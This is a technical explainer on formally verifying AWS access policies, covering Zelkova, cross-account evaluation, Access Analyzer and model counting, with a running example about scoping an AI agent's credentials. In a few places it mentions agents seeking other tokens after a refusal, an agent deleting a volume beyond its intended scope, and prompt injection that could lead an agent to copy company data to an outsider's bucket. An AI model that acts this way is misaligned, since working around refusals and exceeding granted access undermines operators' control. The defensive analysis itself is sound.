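Zelkova checks both directions, so it can report that one policy is less permissive than another, more permissive, equivalent, or incomparable, meaning that each allows something the other doesn't. In 2018 it reported only this result, and its developers planned to add an example request to explain it.

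### Writing a security rule as a policy

To check a policy against a security rule, the user writes a second policy that allows exactly the requests the rule permits. If the second policy allows every request that the policy being checked allows, the policy being checked allows no request that breaks the rule.

Suppose the university wants people to read course files only from its own network, vpc-111bbb222. Backes and colleagues write this limit as two statements:

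1. Anyone may read objects if the request comes from vpc-111bbb222.
2. Anyone may perform any other action.

The second statement is needed because the rule concerns only reading. Without it, a policy that let staff upload files would fail the check. If the author forgets to list a harmless action there, the check raises a false alarm but doesn't miss a violation. Policy Y fails this check because it allows reading from anywhere.

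A user can also set a lower limit by checking that the policy allows everything on a list of necessary permissions. Amazon GuardDuty, a threat detection service, uses Zelkova this way to confirm that a new customer's policy gives it the access it needs. An agent's operator needs both checks, because a policy that allows nothing satisfies every upper limit.

To find public buckets, AWS compares each bucket's policy with a reference policy that gives access to anonymous users. Its blog post describes an owner who wanted to keep one account out of a bucket, but wrote an allow statement for everyone except that account. The formula was:

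(*r* = "test-bucket") ∧ (*p* ≠ "11112222333")

This is true for almost everyone, so AWS flagged the bucket as public. The owner could fix the policy with an explicit deny.

For ReportAgent, the operator could write a limit that allows everything except deleting objects in buckets whose names start with backup-. The service control policy stays within this limit because it forbids exactly those deletions. If the policy made an exception for a folder called tmp, it would fail the check, and a solver could give an example of a deletion in that folder that the policy permits.

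The role's identity policy fails the same check because it allows deletion in every bucket, even though the service control policy would block deletions in the backup buckets. Such false alarms are common when an operator checks one policy at a time, and avoiding them requires a model of how AWS combines policies.

### The ForAllValues trap

Some conditions look restrictive but let everyone in. Backes and colleagues give two policies for a queue in SQS, AWS's message queue service. Both let anyone send a message if the key aws:SourceArn, which identifies the AWS resource behind a request, equals "mytopic". They differ only in the operator:

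- ArnEquals
- ForAllValues:ArnEquals

A reader might expect the longer operator to be at least as strict. In fact it checks that every value in the request matches, and a request without the key has no values that could fail. The formula is:

aws:SourceArn is present ⇒ aws:SourceArn = "mytopic"

An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so anyone can use the queue by sending a request that doesn't include the key. Zelkova correctly reports that the policy with ArnEquals is closed to the world and that the one with ForAllValues is open.

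AWS's *Single-valued vs. multivalued context keys* warns about this. ForAllValues is meant for keys that can hold several values in one request, such as a list of tags. An allow statement that uses it should also include a Null condition set to false, which requires the key to be present. A condition on a single-valued key, such as aws:SourceArn, should omit ForAllValues.

Even AWS's documentation seems to get a related case wrong. *IAM JSON policy elements* includes a deny statement that uses ForAllValues:StringNotLike to block access to S3 unless the resource belongs to one of two listed parts of an organization. A table beside it shows three requests. In the first, the resource's path matches the list, in the second it doesn't, and in the third the key is missing. The table gives the results as match, no match and no match, but by AWS's own rules they should be no match, match and match.

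### Why the problem is hard and AWS runs several solvers

Wildcards make comparing policies PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the set of problems that a program can solve with memory that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this set, and no known method solves all of them quickly.

To find a resource name that matches an allow pattern but no deny pattern, a program may have to track its position in all the patterns at once. With ten patterns of 20 positions each, there can be 20^10, or about ten trillion, combinations.

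Real policies are rarely that complex. In the 2018 test, Zelkova answered 99% of one million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds each, including the time to read the policies and return the result. At the time, AWS ran it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day.

By 2022 Zelkova was generating a billion solver calls a day. University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports about the same daily number for a single solver, cvc5, across several Amazon products. Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty*, published in 2026, says the services run by the group behind Zelkova together process billions of queries a day. These figures count different things, since one question to Zelkova can require several solver calls, but they show that the method works at a very large scale.

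The main practical problem is that solvers are unpredictable. A small change in how someone writes a formula can turn a quick problem into one that a solver never finishes. Backes and colleagues found that two leading solvers, Z3 and CVC4, both failed to answer this question:

*Is there a string that matches* `ab*b*b*b` *but not* `a*b*b*b`*?*

A person can see that the answer is no, because the first asterisk in the second pattern can absorb the extra b. AWS wrote an extension of Z3, called Z3AUTOMATA, for such cases. It converts regular expressions into state machines, which read a string one character at a time, and then compares the state machines.

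Zelkova runs the solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. In a test of two million checks, Z3 was fastest in about 96% and CVC4 in nearly 4%. Z3AUTOMATA was fastest in only 525, but the other two would often never have finished those checks. At that rate, Z3AUTOMATA would be fastest in about 2,600 checks a day if Zelkova ran ten million.

Stubbs, Padhy and colleagues (2023), in *CloudSec*, found independent evidence for using more than one solver. Z3 hung when they used it to try to prove that a policy allowing `/sys1*` is no more permissive than one allowing `/*`, but cvc5 proved it. On another pair of short policies, cvc5 hung and Z3 succeeded. CloudSec translates wildcards in its own way, so the same pairs wouldn't necessarily be difficult for Zelkova.

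Neha Rungta, one of Zelkova's developers, explained in her 2022 CAV keynote that AWS added cvc5 to Zelkova's set of solvers instead of replacing CVC4 with it, because users would have noticed slower answers. By 2025, according to Barnett and colleagues, the set consisted of Z3, CVC4, cvc5 and a newer solver called NFA2SAT.

### How to treat "unknown", and how far to trust a definite answer

Zelkova returns "unknown" if a policy contains something it can't translate or if the solvers run out of time. An operator deciding whether to give an agent a credential should then assume the policy may allow the request in question.

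AWS follows this rule for S3. If a check for public access runs out of time, AWS treats the bucket as public. This is safe, but if the owner has turned on S3's Block Public Access setting, a timeout can lock out legitimate users even though nobody has changed the policy.

A definite answer can also be wrong if the program mistranslated the policy. Torlak (2026) warns in *SymCert* that subtle translation mistakes can make an analysis silently miss access, and that testing alone often fails to catch them. Torlak used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that the translation into formulas is correct for Cedar, a newer AWS language that developers use for permissions inside their own applications. The proofs exposed bugs during development.

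AWS can therefore promise that a policy's property holds in every case when Cedar's analysis confirms it, and that at least one real case breaks it when the analysis reports a violation.

Barnett and colleagues cite a different kind of evidence for Zelkova, more than seven years of production use and heavy testing. This evidence is strong, particularly for common policies, but it is weaker than a proof for unusual combinations of conditions, where testing is most likely to miss mistakes.

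### Independent versions

Zelkova isn't open source, but other organizations have used the published method to build their own tools.

**Stedi**, a company that stores and processes business data on AWS, wanted to prove that its employees could not reach customers' data. Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023), in *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, describe a checker built on Z3. It compares each role with a set of permissions, such as reading and writing any object in S3, and sorts the roles into three groups:

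- "Allowed" roles have all the permissions.
- "Prohibited" roles have none of them.
- "Inconclusive" roles usually have some of them.

An "inconclusive" result, unlike Zelkova's "unknown", means the solver has finished, usually after finding that the role has partial access. When Stedi tested for reading and writing, it expected three allowed roles and no inconclusive ones, but the checker found one inconclusive role that could read any object but not write. For someone trying to protect data from an agent, only "prohibited" is a safe result.

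Stedi's checker was slower than Zelkova on difficult cases. It checked half of 1,000 randomly generated policies in less than 58 milliseconds each and 90% in less than 265 milliseconds, but the slowest took more than 12 seconds. Jeon and colleagues had also seen cases that took a minute or more, and found that wildcards slowed the checker considerably.

The checker also leaves out conditions and resource policies. Leaving out a condition on an allow statement makes a role look more powerful than it is, which is harmless for a safety check. Leaving out a condition on a deny statement is dangerous, because the checker then treats the deny as always applying. A simplified checker should therefore leave out conditional deny statements entirely.

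CloudSec is an open-source Python library that people can use without understanding the solvers it runs on, Z3 and cvc5. Stubbs and colleagues applied it to Tapis, a platform for scientific computing. They analyzed more than 3,000 permissions in one project and proved that only users with a particular role could read or write files in a protected directory. They needed both solvers because each failed to complete some proofs that the other could. In 2023 CloudSec did not yet support AWS policies.

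Researchers have paid less attention to providers other than AWS. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) notes that the literature covers AWS's tools well but includes little work specifically on Azure.

### Is formal proof necessary?

*Stop Guessing and Start Proving* (2022), a talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, argues that Zelkova's formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". The speaker had built a simplified version of Zelkova and still encouraged the audience to adopt such tools.

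Backes and colleagues' own results give the argument some support. In their experience, whenever Zelkova proved that a policy satisfied a rule, the proof came from simple string comparisons, never from complicated wildcards. A simpler program might have reached many of the same verdicts.

The usual alternative is pattern matching, in which a scanner searches the text of a policy for risky constructions. It is fast and easy to understand, and it catches obvious mistakes such as a bucket open to everyone without conditions. But it does poorly on the examples above:

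- **The bucket open to everyone except one account.** AWS lets authors write this exception with NotPrincipal. The policy then contains no wildcard for the principal, so a scanner that looks for one finds nothing.
- **The queue with ForAllValues.** The rule in Tenable's *Ensure there is no IAM policy with a condition element having ForAllValues* looks for the operator with an empty key. The queue's policy names a key, so the rule would not catch it.
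- **A wildcard principal with conditions.** Cloudsplaining's *Roles Assumable by Any Principal with Condition* flags roles that anyone can assume subject to conditions, and advises a person to review the conditions carefully. The scanner leaves open whether they actually keep strangers out, which is what a solver can determine.

A scanner's developers can add a rule for each of these once they know about it. But a stricter rule for ForAllValues would also flag safe policies that include the Null check, unless the developers added an exception for them. With enough such exceptions, the scanner would duplicate part of Zelkova's logic without having been tested as Zelkova has.

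Rungta argues for proof because it covers every possibility, not just those someone has tested or thought of. This matters especially for agents, which can send requests nobody planned. Crane never expected an agent to use a domain-management token to delete a volume, and would have had no reason to test for it.

Careful reading is enough to check ReportAgent's policy, but for a policy with negated conditions or overlapping deny statements, a solver is much more reliable than a scanner or a person. It usually takes less than a second.

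According to the talk, a proof is only as good as the rule it checks, and broad rules are hard to write when the only available operation is comparing two policies.

A solver could correctly prove that the service control policy satisfies a rule against deleting objects in ReportAgent's backup buckets. But the agent can also overwrite those objects, so the operator has to write a rule that covers both s3:DeleteObject and s3:PutObject.

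## Combining several policies in one logical model

Checking ReportAgent's identity policy alone raised a false alarm about deleting backups. If an operator tries to fix this by checking each policy separately and then combining the answers, the check can also miss access that AWS would allow when a request crosses from one AWS account to another. Missing access is a worse mistake than a false alarm. Barnett and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a single request and describe the tool AWS built to solve it.

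### One request under three sets of policies

A role called Ace in account 111 tries to read an object in Photo, an S3 bucket in account 222. Whether AWS allows this depends on both the identity policy on Ace and the bucket policy on Photo.

| Case | Ace's identity policy | Photo's bucket policy | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Lets account 111 read objects | Refuse |
| B | Lets Ace read objects in Photo | None | Refuse |
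| C | Lets Ace read objects in Photo | Lets account 111 read objects | Allow |

Within one account, an allow from either the principal's policy or the resource's policy is usually enough. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* describes a stricter rule for requests between accounts. AWS evaluates the request in both the principal's account and the resource's account, and both evaluations must allow it. Case A fails because no one in account 111 has given Ace the permission, and case B fails because the owner of Photo hasn't agreed to share it.

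In case C the request succeeds even though Photo's policy doesn't name Ace. A bucket policy that names an account "delegates authority to the account", in AWS's words, and an administrator there decides which users and roles receive the access. The bucket's owner doesn't need to know who they are. The administrator can pass on only the access the account received, and AWS's *Policies and permissions in Amazon S3* says the account can't delegate it to a third account.

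Each account's policy can also limit the access that the other's allows. In an AWS example, the identity policy on a developer's role allows every object action, including deletion, in another account's production bucket. The bucket's policy allows the role only to read and write objects, so the role can't delete them.

### Why joining separate answers fails

Suppose an operator asks Zelkova whether each policy allows Ace to read the object Photo/cat.jpg.

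| Case | Does the identity policy allow it? | Does the bucket policy allow it? | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | Refuse |
| B | Yes | No | Refuse |
| C | Yes | No | Allow |

The bucket policy's answer in case C is "no" because its formula requires the principal to be "111", and the request comes from "111/Ace". Cases B and C therefore produce the same pair of answers but opposite decisions, so no rule that combines only the two answers can give the correct decision in both cases.

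If the operator requires two policies to allow access, the analysis wrongly reports that Ace can't read Photo in case C. If the operator relies on the identity policy alone, the analysis gets case C right but raises a false alarm in case B.

A "no" also doesn't distinguish an implicit deny from an explicit one. Suppose a bucket policy allows a role in the same account, but the role's identity policy doesn't. AWS normally grants the request if the identity policy merely lacks an allow statement, but refuses it if the policy contains an explicit deny. In both cases, Zelkova returns "yes" for the bucket policy and "no" for the identity policy.

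Checking each policy separately can also give a wrong answer when the question covers more than one object. Suppose Ace's policy lets Ace read only the folder Photo/public, and the bucket policy lets Ace's account read only Photo/press. Each policy allows some reads in Photo, but Ace can read nothing there because no object falls under both policies. An operator who combined the two answers would wrongly conclude that Ace can read part of the bucket.

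### How IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer works

AWS's tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, evaluates the same policy under different principals. Its developers designed a small language between the authorization engine's code and the public documentation, in which each line of a program corresponds to a line of the engine's code. Translating the code directly into logic would have produced formulas that are hard for both solvers and people to analyze, because the code is written for speed. The documentation is easier to read but doesn't match the code closely enough to test one against the other.

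Barnett and colleagues give a simplified version of what the engine does with Ace's request:

1. Evaluate the bucket policy as if account 111 had made the request.
2. Evaluate the bucket policy again with Ace as the principal.
3. Evaluate the identity policy with Ace as the principal.
4. If any of these evaluations finds an explicit deny, refuse the request.
5. Otherwise, allow the request if the identity policy allows it and the bucket policy allows either Ace or the account.

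The small language has "and", "or", "not", a way to name intermediate results, and three basic tests. `EvalCtx` uses Zelkova to determine whether a policy gives a certain outcome for a certain principal, action and resource. `PrHasArn` checks the principal's identifier, and `ActPrHasType` checks whether it is, for example, a user, a role or a session of a role. In words, the program for Ace is:

- *AllowI*: the principal is 111/Ace, and the identity policy allows 111/Ace.
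- *AllowR*: the bucket policy allows 111/Ace.
- *AllowDelegateR*: the principal is a role or a user, and the bucket policy allows 111.
- *Decision*: *AllowI* ∧ (*AllowR* ∨ *AllowDelegateR*)

The program checks the principal's type because delegation works differently for each type. For a role's session, authority can pass from the account to the role and then to the session. The program handles these longer chains, which matter for agents such as ReportAgent that work through a session.

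#### The formula for Ace

The tool replaces each part of the program with Zelkova's formula for the policy concerned. In case C, the action *a* must be s3:GetObject (call this condition *g*), and the resource *r* must match "Photo/\*" (condition *f*). The combined formula is:

(Ace = Ace ∧ *g* ∧ *f*)

∧ [ (Ace = account 111 ∧ *g*)

∨ (account 111 = account 111 ∧ *g*) ]

The first line comes from the identity policy. The other two come from the bucket policy, first with Ace as the principal and then with the account. They don't test the resource, because the bucket policy covers every object in Photo. For a request to read Photo/cat.jpg, the formula becomes:

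(true ∧ true ∧ true) ∧ [ (false ∧ true) ∨ (true ∧ true) ]

= true ∧ [ false ∨ true ] = true

In case A there is no identity policy, so the first line is false and so is the whole formula. In case B there is no bucket policy, so the two lines in square brackets are false, and the formula is false again.

The formula also covers requests that no one has thought to test. Removing the comparisons whose results are already known leaves *g* ∧ *f*, or in full:

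*a* = "s3:GetObject" ∧ *r* matches "Photo/\*"

This is everything Ace can do in Photo under the two policies. A solver can compare it with a security rule just as it would a single policy. Because *a* and *r* have the same values throughout the formula, the solver can't satisfy the identity policy with one object and the bucket policy with another, which prevents the mistake with the two folders.

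Neither policy in case C contains a deny statement. If Photo's policy had one, the engine would check it against the account as well as against Ace. This helps explain another AWS warning about NotPrincipal. An author who exempts only a role from a deny statement may block its entire account, including the role, so AWS tells authors to exempt the account too.

#### Adding the other policy types

The formula for a request within one account needs two changes before it applies between accounts. Following AWS's rules, it becomes:

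*allow* = ¬*D* ∧ *R* ∧ *S* ∧ *I* ∧ *B* ∧ *T* ∧ (*Q*ₐ ∨ *Q*ᵣ ∨ *Q*ₛ)

As before, *D* is true if any policy contains an explicit deny. The SCPs (*S*), identity policy (*I*), boundary (*B*) and session policy (*T*) are those that apply to the principal. The resource control policies (*R*) are those that apply to the resource's account. The three *Q* terms are true if the resource's policy allows the principal's account, role and session, respectively. A policy that allows everyone makes all three true.

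First, the identity policy must now allow the request, even if the resource's policy allows it. Second, a bucket policy can no longer get around the role's boundary by naming the session, because AWS limits that exception to requests within one account.

### Testing the model against the engine

Barnett and colleagues tested the documentation as part of a three-way comparison between the engine, the documented rules and the new model. Random tests would have been mostly meaningless, because a random request is rarely related to a random policy. Software that automatically explores a program's paths handled the complicated text inside policies poorly.

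The team therefore generated tests that varied only which types of policy were present and whether each one allowed, implicitly denied or explicitly denied the principals involved. The model and the engine gave the same result on all of the roughly 1,500 tests, including the two edge cases missing from the documentation.

The tests leave out most of the ways to write a policy. An allow statement might depend on a wildcard, an address range or a missing key, but the tests cover only whether it allows the request. Barnett and colleagues justify this by pointing out that Zelkova translates the contents of each policy and has been tested for years. This division of work is sensible, although any mistake in Zelkova's translation carries over into the combined model.

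The two parts are also not completely separate. The tests caught the interaction between NotPrincipal and permissions boundaries, which depends on the wording of a bucket policy. They could miss a similar interaction that depends on wording they didn't include.

Changes to the engine could also make the model outdated. In 2024, AWS deployed a new engine written in Dafny, a programming language that lets developers prove properties of their code. According to *Formally verified cloud-scale authorization*, the new engine behaves the same as the old one, and AWS can use proofs to check that later changes don't alter existing behaviour. This makes an unnoticed mismatch between the engine and the model less likely.

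### Speed

IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer handles from hundreds of thousands to more than a million requests a day. In a random sample of one million requests, the median response time was 182 milliseconds and the 99th percentile was 349 milliseconds, roughly twice Zelkova's 99th percentile for a single policy in 2018. An operator who already had the policies could therefore run a combined check before every agent session without a noticeable delay.

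A second test used 3,819 requests from an Amazon security tool. Before the new analyzer existed, the tool's developers had combined identity policies and SCPs into one policy themselves and passed it to Zelkova. Both methods gave the same answer for every request. The new analyzer took about 100 milliseconds longer on average, or 1.31 times as long, and for 99% of requests the difference was at most 332 milliseconds.

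The agreement is reassuring but covers an easy case, because SCPs and identity policies apply to the same principal and a program can combine them without modelling delegation. These requests did not include bucket policies, which cause the problem in Ace's case. The security tool's developers switched to the new model anyway, because it had passed the tests against the engine and let them add resource policies to their checks.

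### Three uses inside Amazon

The security tool regularly audits access to critical resources, such as stores of payment and health records, by looking for every principal that can reach them. It evaluates identity policies, resource policies and the organization's policies together.

**Checking changes to SCPs.** One new SCP can affect every principal in part of an organization. Before Amazon applies a change, another tool checks that the change doesn't allow access that should stay denied or block permissions that applications need.

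ReportAgent's company could use both checks. To stop the role overwriting backups, an administrator might write an SCP that denies all writes to the backup-\* buckets. If the program that makes the backups runs in the same account, the SCP would block its writes too. The second check would reveal this before the company lost a night's backup.

Some AWS services set up resources in a customer's account by assuming a role there. An SCP or a resource policy can block the role's actions even when its identity policy allows them. Before starting work, one such service sends all the relevant policies to IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer and checks every action it needs. If any action would be blocked, the service's staff can resolve the problem with the customer first.

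This third use is the closest to preparing a credential for an agent. An ordinary script usually stops when the provider refuses a request, but an agent may look for a way around the refusal. The PocketOS agent searched for another token after it ran into a credential mismatch. Checking in advance that the credential allows the necessary requests would give an agent fewer reasons to look for workarounds. It wouldn't limit what else the agent could do, so the operator also has to check that requests that should fail would be refused.

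IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer itself is an internal service, but AWS now offers customers findings that evaluate several policy types together.

### ReportAgent's reach beyond its own account

ReportAgent's identity policy covers `arn:aws:s3:::*`, which AWS's *How Amazon S3 works with IAM* defines as all S3 buckets and objects. A bucket's identifier contains no account number, so the pattern also matches buckets in other accounts. The earlier count of 39 readable buckets included only those in ReportAgent's own account.

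Suppose the company's analytics team has a separate account in the same organization. That account contains a bucket called forecasts, whose policy lets ReportAgent's account read and write objects. The team added this policy for a dashboard and does not know about ReportAgent.

As in case C, the bucket's owner has delegated access to the account, and the role's identity policy grants it to the role. ReportAgent's boundary and SCP both allow the request, so the role can read and overwrite every forecast. It can't delete them, because the bucket policy doesn't allow deletion.

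| Action | Buckets in ReportAgent's account | Buckets after adding forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Read objects | 39 | 40 |
| Write or overwrite objects | 39 | 40 |
| Delete objects | 33 | 33 |

This extra access arose without any change to the role or anything else in its account. To find it, the operator needs the bucket policies from every account in the organization, and someone in each account has to collect them. Whoever collects them should also check for access control lists, an older S3 feature that can give another account access even when the bucket has no policy.

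#### Buckets outside the organization

An operator can't collect the policies of buckets that belong to strangers. Anyone with an AWS account can create a bucket and allow ReportAgent's account to write to it. On its security blog, AWS describes a developer who sets up a bucket like this in a personal account and uploads company data with company credentials. An attacker who planted instructions in the agent's input could get the agent to copy the sales data to such a bucket. AWS would allow both the read from sales-data and the write to the attacker's bucket.

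The role can also use any bucket whose policy allows access to everyone. According to AWS, a principal from another account still needs permission from its own identity policy, but ReportAgent's pattern provides it. Removing that permission wouldn't stop the agent from reading a public bucket, because it could send the request without a credential.

A wrong name can have the same effect by accident. S3 identifies a bucket by its name. AWS's *Verifying bucket ownership with bucket owner condition* gives the example of a developer who forgets to update an application's settings before release, so the application writes production data to a bucket in the developer's test account and every request succeeds.

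A program can prevent this by including the expected owner's account number in each request, so that S3 rejects it if the owner is different. But an agent that writes its own requests can leave the number out, so the check helps prevent mistakes but doesn't reduce the credential's reach.

#### Making the count finite

A company can block access to outside buckets with an SCP that denies access to any resource whose `aws:ResourceOrgID`, the ID of the organization that owns it, doesn't match the company's own. Companies often need exceptions for partners' buckets or for those AWS uses for its own services, such as the store of ready-made models for SageMaker, its machine-learning service.

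An exception based only on a partner's bucket name is risky. If the partner deletes the bucket, someone else may be able to create one with the same name and inherit the exception. AWS recommends a second deny statement that ties the name to the partner's account number. Since March 2026, customers can also create buckets in a namespace reserved for their account, which should prevent others from taking those names (AWS, *Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets*, 2026).

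Even with the SCP, ReportAgent could still reach forecasts, because that bucket belongs to the same organization. To exclude it, the operator can add a condition on `s3:ResourceAccount` to the allow statement in ReportAgent's identity policy. The condition can limit a role to buckets owned by particular accounts, so the operator doesn't have to list each bucket. If it names only ReportAgent's own account, the role can again read 39 buckets, and the operator can verify that number without seeing any other account's policies.

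## Listing and counting what a credential reaches

A solver can confirm that ReportAgent reaches no bucket outside its own account, but only if someone thinks to ask. A reviewer who doesn't know what to ask needs a complete list of what the credential reaches, short enough to read.

The list has to describe groups of requests rather than individual ones. A program could use the solver to find allowed requests one at a time, excluding each before searching for the next, but it would never finish in practice because AWS has 10^12 possible account numbers and there are 2^128 IPv6 addresses.

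### Stratified predicate abstraction

*Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, a 2020 paper by Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, describes AWS's method for producing such a list. A *predicate* here is a simple description that covers many requests, such as "the request comes from the network vpc-a". The method is called *stratified* because it works in layers, from broad predicates to narrow ones.

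The paper's example is a policy with three statements:

1. Allow requests from the network vpc-a or vpc-b.
2. Allow requests from the organization o-2.
3. Deny requests from vpc-b unless they come from the organization o-1.

The program collects candidate values from the policy, which mentions two networks and two organizations. The policy treats all other networks alike and all other organizations alike, so there are three cases for each and only nine kinds of request.

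| | From o-1 | From o-2 | From another organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| From vpc-a | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| From vpc-b | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| From another network | Deny | Allow | Deny |

A list of the five allowed kinds would be correct but longer than necessary. The whole top row fits in one line, because the organization makes no difference for requests from vpc-a. Checking every combination also becomes slow as policies grow, since ten keys with three kinds of value each would give 3^10, or 59,049, combinations.

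The program starts with the broadest candidate, "any request", and uses Zelkova to check whether it contains an allowed request that no narrower candidate covers. If so, the candidate becomes a finding. If not, the program replaces it with narrower candidates, leaving out any that a finding already covers.

| Candidate | Requests that no narrower candidate covers | Does the policy allow any of them? | Result |
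|---|---|---|---|
| Any request | Another network and another organization | No | Refine |
| From vpc-a | vpc-a and another organization | Yes | Finding |
| From vpc-b | vpc-b and another organization | No | Refine |
| From o-1 | Another network and o-1 | No | Refine |
| From o-2 | Another network and o-2 | Yes | Finding |
| From vpc-b and o-1 | vpc-b and o-1 | Yes | Finding |

The program stops after six questions with three findings: requests from vpc-a, requests from o-2, and requests from vpc-b that also come from o-1.

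Every request that the policy allows falls under at least one finding, so the list is sound. A reviewer who accepts every finding can accept the whole policy. But a finding can include requests that the policy denies. For example, the second finding covers all requests from o-2, including those from vpc-b, which the third statement blocks.

If the program applied the same method to ReportAgent's combined rules, with the three object actions and the bucket names as candidates, it would find that the role can read, write and delete objects in "any bucket". Each finding is valid because the role can do all three in ordinary buckets. But the list would no longer show that payroll is off limits or that the role can't delete backups. A reviewer who cares about an exception still has to query the solver about it directly.

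Backes and colleagues tested the method on 1,387 randomly chosen policies that customers were using. They excluded those with fewer than ten possible findings, which left only 165, so most of the policies were simple. The remaining 165 had a median length of 91 lines, and the longest had 810.

- For 85% of these policies, the program reported at most half of the possible findings, and for 64% at most a fifth.
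- The median policy required questions about 22% of the possible findings. For 15% of policies, the program had to check all of them.
- It took less than 430 milliseconds per finding for every policy but one, which took about 2.3 seconds.

The method is fast enough to run whenever a policy changes. The evaluation measured how short the lists were, but not whether people who read them understood their policies better.

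### Findings about outsiders

AWS runs this method in IAM Access Analyzer, which it launched in December 2019. The customer chooses an account or an organization as the analyzer's *zone of trust*. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, the service reports each resource policy that lets a principal outside the zone reach a resource inside it. It treats sharing within the zone as safe and doesn't report it.

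The analytics team shared the forecasts bucket with ReportAgent's account. The analyzer would report that this account can read and write the bucket if the zone were the analytics account, but not if it were the organization. Even then, it wouldn't name ReportAgent, because the service doesn't examine the users, roles or policies of outside accounts.

IAM Access Analyzer bases its external access findings on policies, not access logs, so they show who could use a resource, whether or not anyone has. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that when the service can't fully determine whether a statement grants outside access, it reports a finding anyway. AWS accepts some false alarms to miss fewer cases of outside access.

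The service still has blind spots. It doesn't report access by service principals, the identities that AWS's own services use. If a bucket's policy lets an AWS service write to it, an agent that can configure the service may be able to write there indirectly, and no finding would mention the bucket. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access* lists several narrower gaps:

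- For Lambda, the service checks policies on functions and layers but not those on aliases or particular versions of a function.
- For the database service RDS, it checks who can use snapshots (saved copies) but not who can use the database itself.
- For an encryption key whose policy doesn't let the service read it, the result is an "access denied" error. As with any unreadable policy, the operator should assume that the key's policy might allow anything.

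An external analyzer also covers only the AWS region where the customer created it.

### Findings about the customer's own users and roles

In June 2025, AWS added internal findings, which show who within an organization can reach selected resources. These are more useful for checking an agent's role, since the role normally belongs to the same organization as the data.

The customer chooses a zone of trust, then the resources to monitor. For internal findings, the zone determines which users and roles the service considers. The service combines resource policies, identity policies, service control policies, resource control policies and permissions boundaries, and creates a finding for each principal that can reach a monitored resource. AWS says each finding includes the allowed actions, their conditions and the effect of the organization's policies.

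AWS's list of policies doesn't include session policies, so the findings describe what a role can do rather than what one temporary session can do. The service also can't produce internal findings for organizations with more than 70,000 users and roles.

External analyzers support 15 types of resource, but internal analyzers support only six: ordinary S3 buckets, S3 directory buckets (built for speed), DynamoDB tables, DynamoDB streams, and two kinds of RDS snapshot. AWS's programming reference lists the same six. The types that internal analyzers don't support include IAM roles, encryption keys, secrets, Lambda functions and message queues.

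Findings can also be out of date:

| What changed | When the service updates its findings |
|---|---|
| A resource's own policy | Within about 30 minutes (external findings) |
| The account-wide setting that blocks public access to S3 | Within 6 hours |
| An S3 access point that spans several regions | Within 6 hours |
| A resource control policy | Within 24 hours |
| Any policy that affects internal access | At the next daily analysis |

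On rare occasions the service doesn't receive notice of a policy change and detects it only in the periodic scan, which can take 24 hours. AWS lets customers request a new scan of a resource that appears in a finding. An agent can use a new permission almost at once, so an operator who relies on yesterday's findings may overlook access granted this morning.

### Turning the findings around

Access Analyzer starts with a resource and lists the principals that can reach it. An operator who is about to give an agent a credential has the opposite question. If *F*(*r*) is the set of principals in the findings for resource *r*, the resources that principal *p* can reach are:

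*reach*(*p*) = { *r* : *p* is in *F*(*r*) }

To compute this, the operator can:

1. Create an internal analyzer for every supported resource in the organization, in each region where the company has resources.
2. Wait for the first analysis, then download the findings with the ListFindingsV2 call. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer filter keys* describes filters, such as one for the resource, that can split a large download into parts.
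3. Keep the findings that name the agent's role, and group them by resource and action.
4. Compare the result with the list of monitored resources, to distinguish resources that the role can't reach from those that the service never checked.

With its identity policy limited to buckets in its own account, ReportAgent should produce these results:

| Resource | Findings that name ReportAgent |
|---|---|
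| 33 ordinary buckets, including sales-data | Read, write and delete |
| 6 backup buckets | Read and write |
| payroll | None, because the bucket's policy denies access |
| DynamoDB tables | None, because the boundary doesn't allow access |
| The Lambda function etl-nightly | None, because internal analyzers don't support Lambda |

The last three rows look identical in the download, but the role does have access in the last one. ReportAgent can replace the code of etl-nightly, which may be its most dangerous permission, and this method can't detect that. For the same reason, the method would miss a secret that the role can read or another role that it can assume.

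The method also misses anything outside the organization, such as a third party's bucket that accepts the company's data. It doesn't show whether the role can create resources, such as expensive machines, because its findings cover only existing ones.

Cost is another limit. External findings are free, but AWS markets internal findings for "critical" resources and charges by the number of resources monitored each month, so monitoring everything to check one role would be expensive. An operator who has all the policies can instead fix the principal in the combined formula and check each resource in the account, including types that Access Analyzer doesn't support.

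### Counting allowed requests

Long lists of what credentials reach are hard to compare. *Model counting* gives a number instead. A model of a formula is a set of values that makes the formula true, so the number of models of a policy's formula is the number of requests the policy allows.

*Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) uses this number to measure how permissive a policy is. The paper's open-source tool, Quacky, translates a policy into a formula much as Zelkova does, then passes it to a model-counting program. That program builds a state machine that accepts exactly the allowed strings, and counts the paths that end in an accepting state.

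In one test, a policy allows two S3 actions on two resource patterns, `arn:aws:s3:::foo*` and `arn:aws:s3:::bar`. The asterisk matches any number of characters, so the count is finite only if the length of the whole name is limited. Each character can take 256 values.

The part of the first pattern before the asterisk is 16 characters long. With a limit of 16, the asterisk can match only the empty string, which leaves two names and therefore 2 × 2 = 4 requests. With a limit of 17, it can also match any single character:

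2 × [(1 + 256) + 1] = 516

With a limit of 18, it can match up to two characters:

2 × [(1 + 256 + 256²) + 1] = 131,588

At a limit of 21, the count is about 2.2 trillion, although neither the policy nor the customer's buckets have changed.

Quacky counted each of these within a second. Eiers and colleagues compared it with the simpler approach of using a solver to find one request at a time. With the limit at 18, the solver found only 3,446 of the 131,588 requests before timing out at 20 minutes.

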